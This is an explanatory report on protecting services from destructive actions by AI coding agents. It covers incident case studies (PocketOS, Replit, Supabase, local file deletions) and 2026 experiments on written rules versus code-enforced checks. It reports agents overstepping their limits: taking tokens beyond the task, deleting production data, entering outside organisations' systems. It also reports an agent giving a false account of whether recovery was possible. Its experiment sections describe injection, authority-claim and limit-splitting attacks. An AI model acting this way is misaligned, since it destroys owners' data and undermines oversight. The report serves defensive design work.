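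Attestation also gives the service evidence about the harness itself. In a typical design, protected hardware computes a hash of the program as it starts and signs the hash together with a random number from the service. The random number prevents the client from reusing an old signed hash. The service compares the hash with a list of approved harness versions and can allow deletions only from those versions.

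Attestation lets a service check which program started, but not whether anyone clicked "approve". The game verifier has the same limit, though attestation makes it much harder to pass off an altered harness as the approved one. If the approved harness always shows a confirmation prompt before a deletion, the service has fairly good evidence that the prompt appeared. But many harnesses let their owners turn these prompts off, so the hash has to cover the settings as well as the code. The service also has to make sure that no other program on the machine can use the harness's token. A provider that required attestation would have to keep its list of approved hashes current for every harness its customers use, and would shut out customers who write their own.

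The mechanisms differ mainly in how much the service learns about the particular action:

| Mechanism | What the service learns | What it still has to trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3's MFA Delete | Someone supplied the root user's current code | The owner's care with the code | Available in S3 |
| Step-up authentication | How and when the user logged in | The client's choice of action | IETF Proposed Standard since 2023 |
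| Rich authorization requests | The operation and object the user agreed to | The authorization server's consent screen | IETF Proposed Standard |
| CIBA | The user agreed on another device | The authorization server, and the client's wording if it adds no details | Final OpenID specification since 2021 |
| AP2, user present | The user signed this checkout | The screen and the signing key | In development at FIDO |
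| AP2, user absent | The limits the user signed in advance | The agent's choices within them | In development at FIDO |
| Marked agent traffic | The request came through a known gateway | The absence of other routes | Depends on the cloud provider |
| Attestation | Which harness program started | The hardware maker and the harness's developer | No common scheme for harnesses |

### The limits of asking a person

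Every confirmation takes attention. If an agent makes 200 deletions a day and a person needs 20 seconds to read each request properly, reading them all takes more than an hour. The person will probably start approving without looking, as harness users already do with most prompts. Moving the prompt from the harness to a phone makes it harder to forge, but the person may still approve it without reading it.

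Vercel recommends requiring approval only for irreversible actions and leaving the rest to automatic rules. Delayed deletion makes most deletions reversible, so fewer need approval. If only three of the 200 deletions are immediate purges, the service has to ask three times, and the person can read the requests in a minute. Step-up authentication can also prompt people too often. Bertocci and Campbell warn that very short-lived tokens lead to frequent prompts if the client also uses them for routine work.

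Many services have no second channel. Their customers hold a fixed key and have never registered a phone, and the person who set up the agent may have left the company. An agent that works at night may need an answer while everyone is asleep. The service can let the request expire, which is safe but stops the work, or accept limits signed in advance, which gives some of the decision back to the agent. If a person runs the agent on the same phone that receives the approval prompts, the second channel may not be separate.

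Even a careful reader can approve a deletion without understanding its consequences. A phone may correctly show that a storage volume holds 40 gigabytes, but the owner may not know that the nightly backups are on it. The service can warn about the backups if it manages them, but not about another company's program that reads the data every Monday, because it has no record of that program's purpose.

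The harness may have more information in such a case, since the agent might have read about the Monday job in the project's files an hour earlier. It could send that information with the request, and the phone could show it separately as the agent's unverified account. The owner would then see the agent's stated reason for the deletion alongside the facts the service can verify. This makes the confirmation more useful if the harness hasn't been compromised. A compromised harness could give the owner a false reason, but it couldn't misrepresent which database is affected.

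## Reports of agents destroying data

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, already delayed deletions made on its website so that customers could cancel them, but the agent used Railway's programming interface (API), where deletions took effect immediately. Both companies have published detailed accounts, from which readers can work out how other safeguards would have changed the outcome.

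### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model running in the coding program Cursor, which served as the harness. It was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.

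The agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the token and the volume's ID, a string of letters and digits that does not show whether a volume belongs to staging or production. Railway deleted the production volume, and the whole process took nine seconds.

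The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and explains that the API had always carried out authenticated requests immediately, as customers' deployment scripts expected. The website delayed the same action by 48 hours. According to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, Railway's chief executive used disaster backups to restore the data within an hour on Sunday evening.

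The reason the harness let the request through is less clear. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands harmful to production systems. He doesn't say whether PocketOS had switched them on, or whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command. After the data was restored, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement about their part in the deletion.

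### Where the two accounts differ

Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS had used the broadest kind, which covers everything in an account. Railway also offers tokens for one workspace or one project, and its *Public API* documentation says that a project token works in only one environment.

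Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments, but he has a point about operations. Account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, and Railway does not describe any of them as limited to certain operations. If PocketOS needed to change the domains of its production system, a project token for production might also have allowed the deletion. Railway's fourth option, OAuth, offers finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside apps that act for a user. Both sides agree that the token creation page did not make the differences clear.

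They also describe the backups differently. Crane cites a warning in Railway's own documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that the API call made the backups look unavailable on the website, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups for every customer at another location. Both descriptions can be true, because Crane had no backup he could use himself and did not know about the one Railway had.

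Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, but did not say how much. The Deep Dive reports that a three-month gap remains, and Techzine says that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of recent months. Both statements match Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery, so the two outlets may have repeated an outdated detail.

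### What Railway changed

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288*, and now delays deleting the backups too. It also promised to make each token's scope clearer.

Abdelwahab also recommends other ways for agents to use Railway, including a server that offers them a fixed set of tools. The customer logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets short-lived tokens that are not stored on disk. Abdelwahab overstates the protection by claiming that this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". An agent can still pick the wrong object with a permitted tool, or find an old token in a file and use the API anyway.

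Railway's own agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review before it takes effect. Railway controls both that agent's harness and the service, so it can make sure that the two work together. But PocketOS was using Cursor, and staging in Railway's agent does not stop a different agent from destroying data with a token that has broad permissions.

### The agent's "confession"

Afterwards, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent quoted its instructions and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a confession, and many news reports repeated it.

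The reply does not establish why the model deleted the volume. When the model wrote it, the conversation already contained the instructions, the deletion and an upset user's question. A model can produce a plausible admission from that material whatever led to the deletion. The reply also overstates the model's fault, because the rule it quotes forbids destructive *git* commands, which change the stored history of a program's code, and deleting a volume is not a git command.

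Such statements can be unreliable. In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit, an AI coding and hosting company, deleted a production database. It told the user that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway, Fortune (2025) reports. The agent also said it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware.

Other records are better evidence. The log of an agent's session shows which files it opened and which commands it ran, so an investigator can check whether it really skipped the documentation. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes how a team used this method after a coding agent emptied the team's production database. The team found no explanation in the application's logs or recent code changes, so it reconstructed the events from the database itself and the transcript of the agent's session.

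### The same request with one thing changed

A narrowly scoped token, separate confirmation, or a harness that kept the token out of the agent's reach would probably have stopped the PocketOS agent's deletion request from succeeding. Delayed deletion would only have made the deletion easy to undo, and a yes-or-no question might have made no difference.

If the token had allowed only changes to domains, Railway would have rejected the request. A token limited to the staging environment would also have protected the production volume, but PocketOS could not have used it to manage production domains. Either restriction would have worked only if no other file contained a broader token, and the agent had already looked beyond its task for a token.

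With delayed deletion, Railway would still have accepted the request and taken the volume offline. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he would have had almost the full 48 hours to cancel. The rental firms might have lost their bookings for a few minutes instead of a weekend.

Several commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, expected the agent to answer yes to a yes-or-no confirmation and carry on. Another thought it might stop and reconsider, but Railway could not have relied on that. Crane's list of demands includes a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, but his first example is typing the volume's name, which an agent can easily do.

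Commenters also pointed to the deletion protection in Amazon's and Google's clouds. On Amazon's, a customer can mark a database as protected, and no one can delete it until a separate request removes the mark. This stops scripts from deleting a database by accident, but an agent whose token can also remove the mark could send both requests.

With separate confirmation, Railway would have held the request and asked Crane on his phone whether to delete a production volume. He had not asked for any deletion, so he would presumably have refused.

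Many harnesses keep the tokens they are configured with out of the model's reach, but PocketOS's token was in an ordinary file that nobody had connected with the task. To keep the agent from using it, the harness would have had to run the agent in a sandbox without that file or block its commands from contacting Railway.

An approval prompt in Cursor would have been less certain to help. Crane would have seen a web request with a long ID, and he might not have realised that the ID referred to his production volume. A better prompt would look up the ID first and display the volume's name and environment.

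Crane concludes that enforcement belongs in the API, the token system and the code that handles deletions, because "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". He is right that system prompts, the standing instructions to the model, don't enforce anything. But code also enforces a sandbox, and PocketOS could have used one without any change by Railway. It could also have kept a nightly copy of the database with another provider, which would have limited the loss to a day of bookings.

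### One company on both sides: Replit

Replit's agent deleted the data during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the program. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, was trying out the agent in a 12-day experiment. He had told it not to change the code, but nothing other than that instruction enforced the freeze.

Replit supplied the harness and hosted the database, so it could not blame another company's API. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to NDTV. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases so that an agent working on new code would no longer reach live data. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

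Masad said that Replit already kept backups and offered a one-click restore, according to The Stack. According to Lemkin's own site, SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, which may explain its false answer. An undo function helps only if the owner learns about it in time, and here the agent gave Lemkin wrong information about it.

### A deletion hidden in a comparison: Supabase

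In late July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to a personal website's production database, hosted on Supabase, and allowed the agent to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. Within ten minutes, all 22 tables were gone. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post about the incident in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

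The agent had used Prisma, a tool for managing databases. Its command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of a database's structure and may need a "shadow database", a disposable second database in which Prisma replays all earlier changes. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of each run without a confirmation prompt. The agent gave the address of the production database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied production and began to rebuild it from outdated files. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

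A harness that searches commands for words such as "delete" or "drop" would not have stopped this incident. It would have had to account for what Prisma does to the database named in that setting. The service also had little basis for refusing the commands, because they came over a connection with full rights. The developer could have prevented the loss with a read-only account or a separate test database.

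On 22 May, four weeks after the PocketOS deletion, *Production Data Loss* (yura250292, 2026) reported that the same Prisma command had emptied a Railway customer's production database. The 50-gigabyte volume still existed, but the database on it had shrunk to 9.5 megabytes. Railway's new delay would not have helped, because it applies to deleting volumes and nobody had deleted this one. People make this mistake too. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* describes how another customer, azarapersi, personally ran the command and passed the wrong address.

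Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person consents. On 17 July, Prisma (2026) announced that it had extended this check to another command. Eleven days later, the agent emptied the Supabase database with a command that the check did not cover.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes Prisma's response and argues that warnings fail with agents, partly because the tool's error messages name the option that overrides the warnings. In one case he cites, a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables. The new version, Prisma 8, has no shadow database and no command that resets a database, and it compares versions without connecting to a database. If an update to a development database would destroy data, the tool lists the affected columns and tables, and an override covers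 only that list.

Madden calls such losses "tool failures", a description that suits Prisma because it has a new tool to promote. But he acknowledges that no tool can stop a program with the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma therefore plans a service that changes the database on the customer's behalf, so that the agent never receives those credentials.

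### When no service stands in the way

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, had taken 103 seconds to delete 48,218 files from a live project on the developer's own computer. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for a series of repairs on copies of the files and told the agent to leave the originals alone.

Before the last repair, the agent tried to remove an old test copy. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another location, in this case the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the agent had written a deletion script with a safeguard against following symbolic links. Junctions are a different kind of link, so the script followed them and deleted live files. Only 7,332 of the 55,550 deleted files belonged to the test copy.

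The script also destroyed the project's Git repository, which stored earlier versions of the files, because it was in the same folders. The developer had no copy elsewhere. The backups that PocketOS could see were likewise stored with the original data.

"Never trust the client" does not help here because there was no server. The script ran with the developer's permissions, so the operating system let it delete the files. Claude Code lets users block individual tools and limit which folders it can access. A sandbox that allowed changes only to the test copy would have prevented the loss if it checked where each junction led as well as the path in the command.

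Deleted local files can still be recovered if a cloud service has a copy. In November 2026, law professor William Baude asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Claude told him about the mistake and suggested the storage service Dropbox, which he used to recover the files, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports.

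Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to carry on after a mistake, whereas people stop and ask for help. But in the last three cases, Claude stopped and told Baude and the developers of the website and the stock-options project what it had deleted. Such a message gives the owner more time to use an undo function before it expires.

The cause is much less certain in the case of the Swedish television programme *The Challenge Sverige*, which lost the finished edit of a whole season in October. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production company's server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, blames human error and a failed backup but has not entirely ruled out AI involvement, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The raw footage survived, so the company can edit the season again.

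| Case | Check present | Check missing | Who could have added it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Written rules; 48-hour delay on Railway's website | Delay in the API | Railway |
| | | Token limited to domain changes | Railway |
| | | Sandbox without the token file | PocketOS, or Cursor by default |
| Replit, July 2025 | Instruction not to change code; backups | Separate production database | Replit |
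| Supabase, July 2026 | Partial backups | Read-only account or test database | The developer |
| | | Refusal to empty a database already in use | Prisma |
| Local files, September 2026 | Instruction to spare the originals; faulty safeguard in the script | Write access limited to the test copy | The developer, through the harness or operating system |
| | | Copy on another machine | The developer |
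| Law professor, November 2026 | Recovery through Dropbox | Write access limited to the notes in question | The professor, or Anthropic by default |
| Swedish television, October 2026 | A backup, which failed | A working, separate backup | The production company |

### How far the reports can be trusted

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by the data security vendor Cyera, counts such cases. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera reviewed 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. In 188 cases, a company's own agents caused harm without any attacker or malicious employee. Cyera found real damage in 137 cases, 65 of them from deleted data.

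These numbers do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in the same period. Cyera also found that the agents almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask before running dangerous commands. Most coding agents have such access, including those that never delete anything by mistake, so access alone does not explain the incidents. A comparison with agents that caused no harm would be more informative.

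Cyera, which sells protection against this kind of damage, estimates that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The estimate seems to depend on people reading what they approve.

Public reports almost never include averted accidents. In the earlier worked example, a harness stopped 72 of 100 unwanted deletions. The public could hear about only some of the other 28, and those reports wouldn't show whether the harness had stopped any others. Customers who cancel a deletion on Railway's website within 48 hours rarely write about it either. A collection of these reports therefore makes every kind of safeguard look less effective than it is.

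Many of the reports also have only one source. *Incident 1676* (2026), an entry in the public AI Incident Database, lists three reports of the Supabase deletion, but two of them are follow-ups to the Reddit post. One follow-up dates the deletion to early August, although Antipov had written about it on 30 July. The story of the 48,000 files also comes from a Reddit post, which has since disappeared, as TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes.

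Registers can add errors. According to the summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, the agent misinterpreted a routine task, while Crane describes a credential mismatch that the agent tried to fix without being asked.

Sometimes the only evidence for the cause of data loss is the agent's own explanation. In a *Critical Bug Report* on Google's developer forum, a user says Google's coding program Antigravity wiped their Supabase database. The agent said it had been trying to reset an administrator's password. The user probably lost the data, but the report contains no independent evidence of how.

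### Agents in other organisations' systems

In all of these deletions, the agent worked for the person or company that lost the data, or at least had access with their permission. But in 2026, AI laboratories disclosed cases in which their agents had entered the systems of outside organisations.

On 15 October, India's computer emergency response team, Cert-In, warned that several developers had reported that their models went beyond their assigned tasks during research and evaluations on the internet and reached live systems of Indian organisations. The models had accessed business records, including personal data. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* cites a senior official who named the developers as Anthropic and OpenAI and described the damage as relatively limited. Neither company commented before publication.

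"Never trust the client" applies to these cases in its original form. The Indian firms had not chosen the laboratories' harnesses, could not configure them and probably did not know they existed, so the firms had to rely on their own access controls and monitoring to protect their data.

The affected firms could not have relied on a laboratory's harness to keep the agents out, and none of them had noticed the intrusions. The intrusions became known only because the laboratories discovered them in internal reviews and reported them.

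## Experiments on written instructions and enforced checks

Experiments can show how often a safeguard works, unlike public incident reports. Researchers can give a model the same tasks with and without the safeguard and count the forbidden actions. Several papers from 2026 do this for written instructions about what the model may do and for code that blocks forbidden calls.

### A list in the prompt or a list in a proxy

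*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested whether models keep to a list of permitted tools. The experiment used 507 tools for services such as Stripe and GitHub, sorted into domains such as payments and analytics. Each agent had a role that covered one domain, and each of 200 tasks gave it a reason to use a tool from another. A quarter of the tasks named the forbidden operation outright, and a quarter only implied it. Another quarter included a claim of special authority, and the rest began with a harmless request and then moved on to the forbidden step.

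Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received between 71 and 182 tools from both domains with no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and a system prompt that named every permitted tool and prohibited all others. In the third, a proxy between the agent and the tools removed the forbidden ones from the list before the model received it. The table shows how often the model chose a forbidden tool.

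| Model | No guidance | Written list | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written list helped Llama a lot but Qwen only a little. Claims of authority worked best on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and 22% with the list. In one such task, a supposed chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and Haiku selected Stripe's refund tool.

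The zeros in the last column follow from the design. The model had to choose a tool from the list it received, and the proxy had already removed every forbidden tool, so any model would have scored zero on any number of tasks. The proxy also checks the agent's role again when a call arrives, in case the model invents a tool name or copies one from injected text.

This guarantee depends on the tools being labeled correctly. It also depends on attackers being unable to obtain the signing key, because the proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token. The guarantee covers only calls that go through the proxy, and the PocketOS agent's direct web request would have bypassed it.

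The experiment may also make the written list look weaker than it is, because the models had to call a tool even when the right response was to call none. Uppala therefore ran a second test that let them decline to call a tool, using 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the written list, Haiku made no call in 99% of these cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. In the remaining cases, the models could have called permitted but useless tools, so these figures are not violation rates. But Haiku's result suggests that the forced choice may explain much of its 11.5% in the first test.

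The proxy had mixed effects on permitted requests. On 140 of them, Llama succeeded in 82.1% with the proxy and 77.9% with the written list, while Qwen fell from 60.7% with the written list to 48.6% with the proxy. Haiku hardly changed, at 18.6% and 19.3%. The proxy didn't refuse any permitted calls, so Qwen's lower score came from how the model responded to a different list of tools. Preparing that list took a median of 1.5 milliseconds on a single test machine, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to answer.

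### How much the wording matters

Uppala tried only one wording of the written list. Other experiments suggest that the wording and the model can change the result considerably.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, the paper whose file-deletion trials appeared earlier, also reports 4,000 trials that combined permissive or restrictive instructions with familiar or new attack wordings. With permissive instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the forbidden call in 24% of trials with familiar attacks and 7% with new ones. It never made the call with restrictive instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 made no tool calls in its 800 trials. The user's request changed along with the system prompt, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of stricter instructions.

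Written rules can even increase violations. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models that help respond to security incidents, with 800 runs on 200 incidents. Adding the policy to the prompt slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the violations involved steps that required approval. Code that removed these steps from the proposed response reduced the risk without reducing how much of the task the response covered.

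A model may also lack the facts it needs to apply a rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding general company rules to the prompt reduced violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases. The prompt left out facts about the people or objects involved, so even a perfectly obedient model could not always have known which actions were forbidden. This missing information partly explains the remaining 122 violations, and code without the same facts would have had the same difficulty.

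### Access to a tool and permission for one call

The proxy kept an analytics agent away from the refund tool, but it would have shown the tool to a payments agent, and the $5,000 refund would then have gone through. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes access, which determines which tools an agent can call, from authorization, which determines whether the agent may make a particular call with particular arguments.

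ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic built, makes the second decision in code after the model has proposed a call. It applies five checks:

1. The policy must include the tool.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the recipient's account, must have values from an approved list.
3. An amount of money must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If a call could have a repeated effect, it must carry a key that lets the system recognise a second copy.
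5. ScopeGate refuses everything that has not passed the other checks, including calls that cause an error.

Suppose a shop owes a customer $40. Its policy permits refunds of up to $200 to that customer's account. All four calls below use the permitted refund tool:

| Proposed refund | ScopeGate's decision |
|---|---|
| $40 to the customer | Allow |
| $40 to an attacker | Refuse, because the account is not on the list |
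| $5,000 to the customer | Refuse, because the amount is above the ceiling |
| $150 to the customer | Allow, although the shop owes only $40 |

Checking only that each argument has the right type would let all four through, since an attacker's account number is as well formed as a customer's. Fixed limits miss the case in the last row, which a check could refuse only by looking up the order or knowing what refund the user had asked for.

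A model can also get around a limit by splitting an action. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000 because of a $1,000 limit per transaction. With tools and the same prompt, it made two transfers of $1,000. A limit on each call would allow both, so the check also needs to keep a running total.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools an agent can use, but none checks argument values against an authorization policy by default, though programmers can add such a check.

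In a test with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a proposed call that changed the payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate refused the same call because the attacker's account was not on its list of allowed accounts. It also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass its checks, and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that was told why earlier calls had been refused. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. An earlier version of the check, though short, had a serious flaw that let it accept "not a number" as an amount.

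Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate only inside the application that hosted the agent, but argues that a local proxy or a central gateway would give the same protection if every consequential call passed through it. The experiment had no condition with a written prohibition alone, so it does not measure how much ScopeGate improves on instructions.

### Checks that read the database

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested checks that look up the facts behind each tool call, using 50 customer-service tasks from an airline benchmark. The model had a written policy, but the airline's tools did not enforce it. For instance, the cancellation tool would cancel a non-refundable booking as long as it existed.

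Four short pieces of code in the harness, called gates, read the database before each change. One refused cancellations that broke the fare rules, and another refused any change to the number of passengers. The other two covered baggage and changes to records the agent had not read. When a gate refused a call, it returned a reason to the model, which could then try something else.

The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% in 250 trials per condition. A repetition with 750 trials per condition gave almost the same improvement. Both conditions included the written policy, so the improvement came from adding code to the instructions. The gates made no additional model calls, but Reddy and colleagues do not report the delay in seconds. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that experiment.

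Safeguards usually reduce task success, but here they increased it because an unauthorized change made the task fail. Without the gates, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

The detailed results are less favourable to checks in general, because nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. That gate was right every time it fired, while another was right only 5% of the time. The gates also let a call through if their own code crashed. This keeps a faulty gate from stopping ordinary work, but for permanent deletions it is safer to block the call, as ScopeGate does.

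### Limits derived from the user's request

Even a gate that reads the database does not know which of several permitted actions the user wanted. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, propose deriving limits from the request itself. Their example is a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, while injected text tells it to pay the same sum to Mallory. ToolFence handles the task as follows:

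1. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate model receives the user's request and reviewed descriptions of the tools. It cannot see emails, web pages or tool descriptions supplied by outsiders.
2. This model writes limits for the task: the payment tool, the recipient BillPay, the amount $100 and a single use. Ordinary code checks that the values really occur in the request and takes the tool's effect, such as "financial", from a trusted list.
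3. The agent starts work. It may read the injected text and propose a payment to Mallory.
4. Code between the model and the tools compares the proposal with the limits. The tool and amount match but the recipient does not, so the code refuses the call.
5. If the agent proposes the payment to BillPay, the code reserves the single permitted use before it runs the tool. A second payment would fail because no uses remain.

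The user does not have to state every value. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the limit can require that the recipient come from that file. An account number from an unrelated email would then fail the check, even if the agent had legitimately read the email.

The separate model may also omit a step the task needs. ToolFence then uses another isolated model to check whether the missing step serves the request. If the step is approved, ToolFence adds a limit for it and the agent must propose the call again. Ordinary code makes the final comparison, but models still determine part of what it permits.

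Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four benchmarks. The table gives their results for Qwen3-max. In the "Request repeated" condition, the harness only reminded the model of the user's task. This is the closest condition to a written instruction.

| Benchmark and main attack | Successful attacks, no defence | Request repeated | ToolFence | Attack-free tasks completed, without and with ToolFence |
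|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, text in tool results | 21.2% | 9.6% | 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ASB, tool results and stored memories | 40.2% | 36.4% | 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox, tool descriptions | 38.1% | 34.3% | 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB, attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 72.1% | 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

In 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence increased the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, an earlier design that turns the request into a restricted program, also stopped every AgentDojo attack, but it took 81.7 seconds per task and completed only 43.1% of the attack-free tasks.

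In another test, with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the complete system. Without the argument checks, 24.0% succeeded, although ToolFence still restricted the tools. Removing the procedure for approving missing steps, which left only the strict limits, barely changed the attack success rate (4.8%) but reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

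The AgentLAB result shows a limit of the design. An attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a harmful step look necessary for the task, and the reviewing model may approve it. Li and colleagues also describe a banking task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of the user's new landlord. ToolFence allowed the payment because the account number came from the user.

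### Rules written by the application

The harness's developer can also write the limits in advance. *Agenra* provides a policy language for this and a checking program whose core is backed by mathematical proofs. In its main example, an agent must remove the private parts of a report, look up Alice's address and send her the edited report once. The rules specify which tool must have produced the text, which directory supplies the address and how many attempts the agent gets. Agenra depends on the developer to state the limits correctly, whereas ToolFence uses a model to infer them from each request.

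The example also shows how easily someone can get such rules wrong. Suppose an agent may delete databases A and B once each, and the program uses the first permission that fits:

- The original permissions are one deletion of B, then one deletion of A. The agent can delete both in either order.
- A programmer widens the first permission to cover A or B. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up that permission, and the remaining one does not cover B.
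- The agent can instead delete A twice, once under each permission.

A change meant to expand permissions has blocked a legitimate task and allowed a forbidden one. Agenra can check whether new permissions still allow existing tasks, but its developers have to check separately that the new permissions allow nothing harmful.

The experiments compared no guard, a short guard written by hand, and Agenra. All three conditions used the same services, and both guards checked calls before the tools ran. Under a fixed set of 20 attacks without a guard, Qwen sent the unedited report 15 times, and Hermes, another model, sent it once. Neither guard let the report through. With or without a guard, Qwen completed 5 of the 20 attacked tasks and Hermes completed 10. Both models completed all five attack-free tasks in every condition.

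The proofs gave no measurable advantage over the hand-written guard. When the researchers replayed calls from the trials, Agenra's original rules admitted five messages with text from the wrong source, while the hand-written guard admitted none. The proved core worked correctly, but its policy had no rule about where the text must come from. Adding one stopped all five messages. Agenra took between 1.3 and 3.0 milliseconds for a short sequence of tool calls, about twice as long as an unproved version, plus about 22 milliseconds to set up each task.

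In *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a small client beside the agent reports each proposed tool call to a central server. The server decides whether to allow the call by applying fixed rules, consulting a model or asking a person, and the client then carries out or blocks the call. This lets a company manage many agents from one place, and adding the client takes about ten lines of code.

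However, AgentGuard's server is separate from the service that holds the data, so it cannot stop a request that bypasses the client. The aiAuthZ gateway has the same limitation in its default mode. Luo and colleagues report no experiment, so AgentGuard's effects on forbidden actions, task success and delay are unknown.

### What the results support

These experiments support using code rather than written instructions at the boundary between the model and the harness. Written rules ranged from very helpful to harmful, depending on the model and the wording. Code returned the same result for the same call and facts, often with little delay or loss of task success.

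How much a check helps depends on how often the model goes wrong without it. A companion benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic found that 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden call in 60.3% of cases on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 leading models. GPT-4o mini always attempted it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. In *Agenra*'s trials with two recent Claude models, no attack succeeded in any condition, so a guard could not lower the success rate. Rates from small or older models are therefore a poor guide to how much a check would help a current one.

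The most impressive results for checks enforced in code often come from how the experiment was set up. *Delegation Without Trust*, written by employees of a company that sells a similar product, compares agents that share one broad token with agents that receive narrow tokens from a separate program, the broker. Across 2,000 generated scenarios, a compromised helper agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions with the broad token and an average of 1.5 with a narrow one. The 1.5 is just the average number of actions in the task that the narrow token covered. The researchers used scripted agents instead of live models, so they did not measure how many useful tasks agents would still complete. The reported time of about 2.6 microseconds per decision covers only the check itself.

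This evidence does not settle whether a check belongs in the harness or in the service. The harness studies mostly compare a check with no check or with a different kind of safeguard, and they do not repeat the tasks with the same check moved into the service.

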